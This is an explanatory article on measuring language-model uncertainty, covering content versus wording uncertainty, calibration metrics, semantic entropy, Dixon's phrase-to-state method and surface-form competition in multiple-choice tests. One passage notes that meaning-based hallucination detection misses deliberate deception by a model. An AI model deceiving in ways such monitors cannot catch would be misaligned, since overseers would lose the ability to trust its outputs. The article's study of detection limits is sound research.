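# Separating uncertainty about content from uncertainty about wording and format in language-model probabilities

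## What a token probability measures

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write their replies, choosing one piece at a time. Each probability belongs to a particular piece of text, and the same answer can be written in many ways, so the probability doesn't directly measure the model's confidence in the answer. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a model may put only 30% on "Paris" because it often answers "Lyon", or because it often writes "It's Paris" instead.

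People who oversee AI systems cannot check every output by hand, so they want confidence scores good enough to show which outputs need a second look. The need is greater when software agents act on outputs that no human reads, a case that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) raises as a concern.

### Tokens and strings

A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a typical English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front can all become different tokens, so the probability of even a one-word answer can be split across several versions.

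Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that ends the reply.

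The probability of a whole string follows by multiplication. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before token $t$. Suppose someone asks for the first president of the United States, and the model gives "George" .6, then "Washington" .9 once "George" is in place, then .8 to ending the reply there. The string "George Washington" has probability .6 × .9 × .8 = .432. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, counts the ending as part of the string, and rightly. Without it the number would also cover "George Washington, of course" and every other reply that opens with the same two words. Software usually reports the logarithms of these probabilities, or "logprobs", which turn the product into a sum.

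The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it. None of these probabilities exceeds 1, so long strings tend to have low probabilities whatever they assert.

### Content uncertainty and form uncertainty

Here is an invented distribution over complete replies to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
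|---|---|---|
| Canberra | .30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | .30 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | .20 | Canberra |
| Sydney | .20 | Sydney |

No single string has a probability above .30, but the three ways of writing Canberra add up to .80. The split between Canberra and Sydney is content uncertainty, the spread of a model's probability over answers that differ in meaning. The split among the three ways of writing Canberra is form uncertainty, the spread over different wordings, labels or formats of the same answer.

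If the four replies were instead "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", with the same probabilities, the best answer would hold .30. Anyone who saw only the probabilities couldn't tell the two cases apart. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) make this point in *Semantic Uncertainty* with a similar pair of distributions for the capital of France. To separate such cases, they group strings that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities in each group, and compute an entropy over the groups, as the next section shows. Each group is a meaning class, which contains all the strings that count as the same answer to a given question.

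Someone has to decide which outputs count as the same answer, and some cases are unclear. In a coin-toss example from *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) group "heads" with "the coin landed on heads" but ask where to put "probably heads", which names the same outcome but makes a weaker claim.

Content uncertainty can also arise because a question has many correct answers. A model asked to name any Australian city should spread its probability over Sydney, Perth, Hobart and many others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify such cases as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question and would not be removed by further training. They contrast it with *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Both kinds remain after answers are grouped by meaning.

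Uncertainty about form can come from the wording of an answer, as with Canberra, or from the label or format the answer must take. A multiple-choice test with lettered options removes rival wordings, since the model only has to produce a letter. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, thought it crucial that the model see the options first. Otherwise they would not expect calibrated probabilities, because "Washington" would share probability with longer descriptions of the same man. But letters can also introduce uncertainty about form, since a model may write "B", "(B)" or "The answer is B", and may favour some letters regardless of what they stand for.

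The wording of the prompt can also change how probability is divided between phrases with the same meaning. In one of Dixon's examples, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. Their probabilities are .45 and .15 under one prompt, and .20 and .40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total stays at .60.

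Dixon made those numbers up, but measured shifts can be larger. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had written to questions from four datasets, and scored the same answers again after different preceding text. The average per-token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Much of the gap probably arises because a bare question leaves room for full sentences, whereas the original prompt calls for a short guess. But a new prompt can also move probability from Canberra to Sydney, and the score for one string isn't enough to distinguish a change in the expected format from a change in the expected answer.

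### Ways of reading out confidence

A readout is a procedure for getting an answer or a confidence score from a model. The one that takes the least compute uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. For the Canberra question, these are .30 for "Canberra", .30 for "It", .20 for "The" and .20 for "Sydney", but "It" and "The" don't indicate which city the model would name. First-token probability makes more sense where a single token carries the whole response, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, say of true/false and multiple-choice questions.

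A whole-string readout multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a string. An evaluator can compute it for any string, including one the model never wrote, by feeding the string in and recording each token's probability. Because the product shrinks as the string gets longer, many researchers normalise it by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the product raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

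Suppose each word in the Canberra table is one token, except "It's", which is two, and the ending counts as one more. Normalising by length then raises "Canberra" from .30 to .55, "It's Canberra" from .30 to .74, "The capital is Canberra" from .20 to .72, and "Sydney" from .20 to .45. "The capital is Canberra" now scores higher than "Canberra". The four scores add up to about 2.46, so they are no longer a probability distribution, and none of them is the .80 that an evaluator would want for Canberra. Kuhn and colleagues observe that normalising assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which they think is true in some settings and false in others.

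Sampling gives an estimate closer to the .80. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues group the replies by using a second language model to reduce each one to a short answer. Of a hundred replies to the Canberra question, about eighty would say Canberra, however the model worded them. The method needs no access to token probabilities, but it takes more computation, and small samples are noisy. With ten replies, the standard error on a true share of .80 is about .13.

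Another measure is stated confidence, a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes out as text. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical version, in which the model reads its own full response and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. This rating applies to the answer rather than to a particular string, so it isn't divided among different wordings of the same answer. But the model still generates the rating as text, and Dixon warns that it may reflect rounding or instruction-following habits. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence in a correct answer changed with how the answer was written.

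Kadavath and colleagues introduced a confidence score called P(True). The prompt repeats the question, proposes an answer the model gave earlier, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", no longer split the probability, because the model judges a single proposed answer. But P(True) is still a token probability, so a preference for one label can distort it. It also depends on the prompt. In their experiments, P(True) was typically near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, and adding them improved calibration.

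Written reasoning complicates every readout that uses the probability of the answer's tokens. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the answer's probability is conditional on that reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, includes a small experiment in which a model answers, reasons further and answers again, with all the earlier text still in its context. The first answer had a meaningful log-probability, but after one more round the log-probabilities collapsed toward zero, meaning that the probabilities rose toward 1. If a model's reasoning has just concluded that the answer is Sydney, the model will write "Sydney" with near certainty, and any uncertainty will lie in the earlier reasoning steps.

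Evaluators often can't choose freely among these readouts, because access to token probabilities has shrunk. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but withdrew them at 3.1 Pro, and only OpenAI's GPT family still supplied them across several releases. Even that support is incomplete. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the interface for the frontier model Astra returned an error when token probabilities were requested. For such models, evaluators can use only sampling and stated confidence.

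### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual summary of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

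$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the groups.

In a set of ten answers, five have confidence .9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence .6, and three of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are .1 and 0, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error (ECE), is .05, which is good.

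AUROC instead measures the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where .5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Seven of the ten answers are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 13/21, or .62.

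Halving every score, to .45 and .30, doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC is still .62, but the ECE rises to .325. Form uncertainty can halve the scores in this way if a model splits each answer's probability evenly between two wordings and the evaluator scores only one of them. Conversely, because seven of the ten answers are right, a score of .7 for every answer would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of .5, and would be no help in finding the three errors.

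Models split some answers among more wordings than others, so rescaling every score by the same factor can't correct for form uncertainty. Suppose a model puts .80 on Canberra, split across three wordings, and .50 on a wrong answer to another question, which it always words the same way. A whole-string readout gives the right answer .30 and the wrong one .50. This reverses their ranking, and no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can fix it.

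### What the model would write, and what is true

The meaning of a model's token probabilities depends on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities approximate how often one piece of text follows another in the training data. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on examples of good responses, and often on rewards for the replies people prefer. Wagner and Abend point out that rewards go to single replies. A model would get the most reward by putting all its probability on the best reply, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

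Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A base model completing a sentence about the toss should match how people write about coins, which may differ from how the coin lands. A model that must predict the toss does best by always answering "heads", which means giving "heads" a probability of 1. The answer "60%" is correct only when the model is asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend therefore prefer stated confidence, though they grant that current models often state it badly.

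Adding up the probabilities of different wordings doesn't close this gap. The .80 in the Canberra example is the share of replies in which the model would name Canberra. A model trained on text by people who think Sydney is the capital might give Sydney a total probability of .95 across a dozen phrasings, even though that answer is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reports this limit of its own method, which groups sampled answers by meaning. The method can catch answers that a model makes up afresh each time, but it misses deliberate deception and false facts absorbed in training.

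Researchers therefore have to measure whether a distribution over meanings tracks the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues collect questions on which about 70% of a model's sampled replies agree, check whether the majority answer is right about 70% of the time, and repeat this at other levels of agreement. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence passed this test reliably. Instruction-tuned models can fail such tests, but Wagner and Abend think researchers make a category error by expecting them to pass, since a model trained to give the best response has no reason to spread its probability in line with its chance of being right. That's a good argument against assuming that a model is calibrated, but any particular model still could be.

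## The mathematics of separating meaning from wording

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An outcome with probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and a probability of 1/4 gives two. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The entropy of a language model's replies splits exactly into a part about meaning and a part about wording.

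### The identity

Suppose every string has exactly one meaning. The probability of a string is then the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. "It's Canberra" had probability .30 in the earlier example, which is .80 × .375, because Canberra had .80 in all and this wording took .375 of it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all strings gives

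$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning}).$$

The first term on the right is content uncertainty in bits, which Kuhn and colleagues named semantic entropy. The second is form uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning class, weighted by the probability of the class.

The four replies to the Canberra question had probabilities of .30, .30, .20 and .20, for a total entropy of 1.97 bits. The split between Canberra and Sydney, .80 to .20, accounts for 0.72 bits. Within the Canberra class, the three wordings have shares of .375, .375 and .25, with an entropy of 1.56 bits. Weighting this by .80 gives 1.25 bits for wording, and Sydney adds none because it has only one wording. If the four replies had named four different cities, the total would still be 1.97 bits, but all of it would come from uncertainty about content.

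The identity is an old result about merging outcomes. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) show that when a function sends several outcomes to one, the entropy lost is the conditional entropy, which here is the wording term. They also prove that Shannon entropy, the kind used here, is the only choice, up to a constant factor, for which the loss meets three conditions, one of which is that losses add over successive stages. An evaluator can therefore merge wordings into cities and then cities into countries, and the two losses will sum to the loss from merging wordings directly into countries.

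### Why longer replies have more entropy

Suppose the model ends every reply in the Canberra example with one of four closing remarks, each equally likely whatever the answer. The total entropy rises by 2 bits to 3.97 bits. The content term is still 0.72 bits, but its share of the total falls from 37% to 18%. In general, extra text cannot lower the entropy of the string, and if it does not change the answer, the whole increase goes into the wording term.

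Length adds uncertainty only where the model has a real choice of what to write. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) points out that repetition can add almost no uncertainty. A disclaimer that the model includes in every reply in the same words adds no uncertainty.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that the total entropy of a model's replies equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a reply, so the total can be estimated from samples. They drew 100 replies to each of 100 mathematics problems. The average total was about 58 bits for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and about 156 bits for that of Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. If only the final answer counts as content, a thousand equally likely answers would account for only about 10 bits, and nearly all the rest must come from the wording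 and the choice of solution steps.

This is why the entropy or probability of whole strings is a poor uncertainty score for long replies. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of scoring uncertainty and found that several correlated significantly with answer length. Dividing by length doesn't isolate the content term, since it shrinks both terms by the same factor. *U-Space* (2026) cites work in which several scores nominally normalised for length still depended on it.

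### From strings to meaning classes

The identity needs a function that sends each string to a meaning class. Nakkiran and colleagues write it as $B(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply. The probability of a class $m$ is the sum over all the strings that the function sends there:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=m} p(y \mid x).$$

The prompt is an input because whether two strings give the same answer depends on the question. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines two strings as equivalent if they express the same answer to a particular question. For example, "Paris" and "a city in France" are different answers when the question is which city will host a conference, because the second doesn't specify the city. If the question is which country will host it, both mean France.

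The choice of meaning classes determines how the total entropy is split between content and wording. Suppose a model gives probability 0.40 to "Paris", 0.40 to "a city in France" and 0.20 to "Berlin", for a total entropy of 1.52 bits. If the question is about the city, each answer is its own class and all 1.52 bits are content. If it is about the country, the first two answers share a class, so 0.72 bits are content and 0.80 are wording.

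How answers should be grouped also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, had a language model group answers by their core clinical idea. Two answers could be grouped together if they recommended the same drug or the same class of drug, so "amoxicillin" and "a penicillin" could count as one answer. That seems fine for checking whether a model keeps to one line of treatment, but a pharmacist would need to know which penicillin. The paper defends its grouping by arguing that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. This is plausible for comparing answers grouped under the same rule, but a cut-off such as "send anything above 1 bit for review" would mean something different under another rule.

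Classes also must not overlap, which requires sameness to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which compares methods of measuring uncertainty, describes this as the strongest assumption that any of them makes about how replies relate. A judge can easily break it by accepting "about 100 km" and "about 105 km" as the same answer, then 105 and 110, and so on up to 200, even though 100 and 200 are different answers.

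*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) handles borderline cases by asking several variants of a model whether two answers to a question are the same. It uses the variants' lowest probability of "yes" to form a finer set of classes and their highest to form a coarser one. An evaluator could compute the content term for both sets, and a large gap between the two values would show that the result depends on disputed judgements. The method still assumes transitivity within a class, because it compares each new answer with only one representative of the class.

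### Ambiguous strings and strings with no class

If a string can have more than one meaning, the identity needs another term:

$$H(\text{string}) + H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning}).$$

The new term is the uncertainty about meaning that remains after reading the string, and it is zero only when every string has one meaning. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born and gives .60 to "Washington" and .40 to "Oregon", and "Washington" refers to the state half the time and the capital half the time. The entropy is 0.97 bits over the strings and 1.57 bits over the three meanings, which have probabilities of .30, .30 and .40. The simple identity would then give a wording term of −0.60 bits, which is impossible. Putting every "Washington" into one class would avoid the negative number but understate content uncertainty by 0.60 bits.

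Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, start from a general formula in which each string has a probability of belonging to each class. Following Kuhn and colleagues, they then assume that each string belongs to only one class. Keeping the general formula would require probabilities that the model's next-token distribution doesn't supply. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) substitutes values based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A reply that lies between two clusters of embeddings counts partly towards each. This preserves some of the ambiguity, but a reply halfway between two clusters isn't necessarily equally likely to have either meaning.

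Other strings, such as refusals and off-topic replies, fit no class. Suppose a model gives .40 to Canberra, .10 to Sydney and .50 to "I'd have to look that up". If the evaluator drops the last reply and rescales the others to add up to 1, Canberra gets .80 and Sydney .20, as in the original example. A model that declines to answer half the time then looks the same as one that always answers. Putting such replies in a class of their own avoids this and gives a content entropy of 1.36 bits instead of 0.72.

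### Dixon's map from phrases to states

Dixon's July 2026 paper turns these ideas into a measurement procedure. The evaluator lists the few states that matter for a decision, such as "urgent" and "routine", and fixes in advance which phrases express each one. All other phrases go into a residual category. The aim is to recover the posterior, the probability of each state given the evidence.

In the earlier clinical example, rewording the prompt lowered the probability of "urgent review" from .45 to .20 and raised that of "immediate escalation" from .15 to .40, so the urgent total stayed at .60. "Routine follow-up" had the other .40 under both prompts. The string entropy rose from 1.46 to 1.52 bits, but the content term stayed at 0.97 bits, so the whole increase was in the wording term.

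In a fuller version of the example, urgent phrases have a total probability of .60, "routine follow-up" has .25, "insufficient information" has .10 and everything else has .05. The three declared states together have a probability of .95, which is called the listed mass. After adding up the phrases for each state, Dixon divides the three state probabilities by .95 so that they add up to 1, and reports the listed mass separately as a check on coverage. A calibration function then converts these numbers into an estimated posterior. To fit this function, the evaluator needs cases where the right posterior is already known.

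Dixon proves several bounds on the error that results when an evaluator assigns phrases to the wrong state, leaves some out, or miscalculates their probabilities. Summed over the states, the error in the state probabilities is at most twice the total of these mistakes divided by the listed mass. The same mistakes can therefore cause a larger error when the listed mass is small. If they total .03, the error is at most .075 with a listed mass of .80 and at most .30 with a listed mass of .20.

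A similar bound applies to changes to the prompt. If a rewording moves only .01 of the probability over full replies, and the declared states cover everything, the state probabilities can move by at most .02. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a negation that moves .65, which is appropriate because the evidence has changed.

The last step, recovering the posterior, depends on how strongly the phrase probabilities respond when the right answer changes. If the posterior and the phrase probabilities are both measured as logarithms of probability ratios, the recovery error is at most $2\delta/c$, where $\delta$ is the measurement error and $c$ is the weakest response. If $\delta$ is .05 and $c$ is .5, the error is at most .20. If $c$ is close to zero, very different posteriors produce nearly the same phrase probabilities, and the bound is too large to be useful.

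### Dixon's experiments

In one experiment, a model read short market commentaries compiled from Federal Reserve data series and classified the outlook for US shares over the next five trading days as Risk-on, Mixed, Risk-off or Unsure. On 200 held-out records, classifications based on phrase probabilities matched a manually audited reference 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for classifications based on probabilities that the same model wrote out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points. The reference labels were based on what the evidence supported, not on how the market later moved, so the experiment doesn't show that either method can forecast share prices.

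The other main experiment tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), on 520 simulated scenarios with exact posteriors. Dixon fitted the calibration function on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match, was .037 for GPT-4o-mini and .039 for GPT-4.1-mini. Regions designed to contain the right posterior 90% of the time did so in 90% and 94% of the test cases, respectively.

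Before calibration, the entropy of the models' probabilities had essentially no correlation with the entropy of the exact posterior (about −.001). After calibration, the correlation was .742. In one scenario from a companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), the correct probability of a favourable market was .993, but GPT-4.1-mini's raw estimate was .349.

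That companion study, which has the same design, asked the model to answer with a single letter, A, B or C. The July paper likewise describes three permitted codes, which together held more than .999999 of the probability. Each state has only one code, so there are no alternative wordings to add up, and the listed-mass bound matters little because almost no probability is missing. The simulations are therefore good evidence for the calibration step but provide little evidence about grouping phrases by meaning. The market experiment also used a fixed set of responses, so the grouping step, which the clinical example illustrates, is still largely untested.

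Dixon also changed how the prompt presented the evidence, in 24 scenarios with two repeats each. After paraphrasing, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states instead of after them, the figures dropped to 70.8% and 81.3%. Adding up the probabilities of different phrases can't fix this, because the state probabilities themselves changed.

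Dixon also tested whether the method used the evidence, since a method that ignored it would pass any stability test. Removing evidence raised the Jensen–Shannon error by .173 and .200. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios per model, contradictory evidence moved the estimate in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of repeats.

The biggest limitation is that calibration requires known posteriors. A simulation supplies them, but for most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody knows the right probabilities, though the right answer is sometimes known. The calibration also applies only to the model, prompts and states used to fit it. A straight-line fit suggested that the phrase probabilities responded well overall, but the weakest response between individual pairs of scenarios was effectively zero for both models. The recovery bound therefore gives no guarantee that holds across all cases, even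 when the average error is low.

### What the mathematics cannot supply

The identity holds for any set of classes. In the Canberra example, all 1.97 bits are content if every string has its own class, and all are wording if the strings share one class. Both calculations are correct, and only a judgement about what the question means can rule them out.

A formula also can't recover probability that the readout never returned. In an example from Dixon's companion paper, the software reports .55 and .25 for two of four states. The remaining .20 could be split between the other two states in any way, so each should be reported as a range from 0 to .20. Giving them zero would create false certainty. The remainder does cap the total probability of unlisted wordings. When there are too many strings to list, researchers can estimate the class probabilities by sampling replies. But sampling can't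 distinguish two posteriors that lead to the same distribution over phrases, because more samples only measure that distribution more precisely.

The content term also does not measure whether an answer is true, as the earlier example of a model confident in Sydney shows. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains a system to recognise equivalent answers and argues that it should put repeated versions of the same false answer into one class, giving low semantic entropy, which is right for a measure of agreement. A finding of good calibration against the facts applies only to the classes used, because in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues a model can be calibrated for one grouping of its replies and miscalibrated for another.

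## Experiments on competing wordings of the same answer

Form uncertainty became a practical problem in multiple-choice tests. Around 2020, researchers often tested base models without showing them the options. They computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the model's answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued in *Surface Form Competition* that this procedure can mark a model wrong even when most of its probability is on correct answers, because that probability can be divided among several strings that express the same answer. They called this division surface-form competition.

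### The whirlpool bath and the puddle

Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". People pick the whirlpool bath because it is the only sensible option. But a language model gives some probability to every possible string, and "bathtub" is a much more common thing to write. Here are some invented numbers:

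| String | Listed as an option? | Probability after the question | Probability after a neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | No | .40 | .001 | 400 |
| a bathtub | No | .20 | .0005 | 400 |
| puddle | Yes | .05 | .0005 | 100 |
| whirlpool bath | Yes | .02 | .00005 | 400 |

The three strings for a bath have a total probability of .62. But the evaluator compares only the listed options, and "puddle" has a higher probability (.05) than "whirlpool bath" (.02).

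Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar case with GPT-3, a family of base models that OpenAI released in 2020. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the evaluator replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability.

### Dividing by a neutral probability

Their remedy starts from pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. If $x$ is the question and $y$ is an option, then

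$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)},$$

where the second equality is Bayes' rule. $P(x)$ is the same for every option, so ranking the options by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. Each option then gets its score from how well it predicts the same string, and a rare wording is no longer a handicap.

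GPT-2 and GPT-3 give erratic values for $P(y)$, because their training did not prepare them to estimate the probability of a short phrase with no text before it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore replace $P(y)$ with the option's probability after a short neutral prompt that suits the test. For CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". The new score, domain-conditional PMI, ranks options by the ratio

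$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}.$$

In the invented example, "whirlpool bath" now scores 400 and "puddle" scores 100. "Bathtub" would also score 400, so the two correct wordings no longer reduce each other's scores.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 test sets. With the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the method had the best or joint-best accuracy on 10 of the 16. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of them. "Neutral only" means picking the option with the highest probability after the neutral prompt, which omits the question.

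| Test | Chance | Neutral only | String probability | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
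| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Dividing by the neutral probability raised accuracy by almost 25 points on OpenBookQA but lowered it by about 10 on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the drop to the many right answers in ARC-Easy that are stock phrases a textbook might contain, such as a sentence about ocean water evaporating and condensing. Dividing penalises these phrases because they are probable regardless of the question. Holtzman and colleagues think the main task in HellaSwag is to spot endings that are odd whatever came before.

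The "neutral only" column suggests that much of the pattern may have little to do with synonyms. On OpenBookQA, the option that is most probable without the question is right only 10.6% of the time, far below chance, so lowering the scores of common strings helps whether or not they have synonyms. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, choosing the most probable option without the question does better than chance, and lowering the scores of common strings hurts. COPA is an exception, since dividing by the neutral probability helped there even though that probability was slightly informative.

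### An experiment with only one string to score

Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings by flipping items from COPA. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. In the flipped version, the options become the prompts "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The evaluator scores the same string both times, so different wordings of the answer cannot split its probability.

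The flipped version gave more stable scores in the example. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to about −20, which makes the answer about 55 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. In the flipped version, the log-probability of the bar closing was about −12 with either time. The example is good evidence that wording can greatly change a string's probability.

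The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On flipped COPA, string probability, length normalisation and domain-conditional PMI all scored 83.6% with the largest model. The three methods must agree when every option has the same string to score, because length normalisation then divides every score by the same length, and PMI divides by the same neutral probability. They would tie even if competition had never caused a wrong answer, so the tie alone doesn't support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition was the main reason the first two methods had done worse before.

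A better test is whether plain string probability did better once the competition was removed. It did better for four of the eight models, the same for one and worse for three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The flipped sentences may be less natural, as Holtzman and colleagues suggest, which could have hidden a gain. Still, the experiment gives only weak support for their explanation.

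### Measuring how much competition is possible

Accuracy alone can't show how much competition there was, so Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, defined it as a quantity. Let $L$ be the set of listed options, and let $G_\ell$ be the meaning class of option $\ell$, which includes $\ell$ itself. The amount of surface-form competition is

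$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L}\bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr),$$

which is the total probability of all the unlisted wordings of listed answers. In the whirlpool example, it is .40 + .20 = .60.

An evaluator can rarely list every string in a meaning class, so the exact amount is usually unknown. But the meaning classes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Subtracting the listed mass, which is the total probability of the listed options, gives an upper bound:

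$$0 \le \text{SFC} \le 1 - \text{listed mass}.$$

In the example, if the two cups get almost no probability, the listed mass is .07, so the bound is .93. The bound is well above the true value of .60 because it also counts text that expresses none of the options, such as "I don't know". A low listed mass is therefore compatible with competition but doesn't show that any occurred.

A high listed mass can rule out an effect on the answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has .55, "puddle" has .35, and the other .10 is unlisted. Even if the whole .10 belonged to other words for a puddle, the puddle total would be only .45, and the whirlpool bath would still win. Competition cannot change the prediction when

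$$1 - \text{listed mass} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option}).$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this test to six models. Meta's OPT 30B and the GPT-3 models curie and davinci were base models. The other three, FLAN-T5, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, had been trained further, including on instructions. The questions came from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects.

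The researchers compared three prompt formats. The first contained only the question, the second also listed the options, and the third put a letter beside each listed option. The model had to give the full answer in the first two formats and only the letter in the third. Each prompt also contained zero to eight worked examples. The table gives results on MMLU with one worked example. Each pair of numbers shows accuracy and then listed mass, in percent. The last column shows accuracy with lettered options after dividing by the neutral probability.

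| Model | Question only | Options listed | Options lettered | Lettered, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 34 / 3 | 31 / 71 | 27 / 98 | 28 |
| curie (base) | 34 / 3 | 31 / 58 | 26 / 99 | 30 |
| davinci (base) | 39 / 4 | 38 / 80 | 41 / 99 | 29 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38 / 3 | 39 / 85 | 40 / 98 | 30 |
| FLAN-T5 | 34 / 3 | 53 / 93 | 54 / 99 | 38 |
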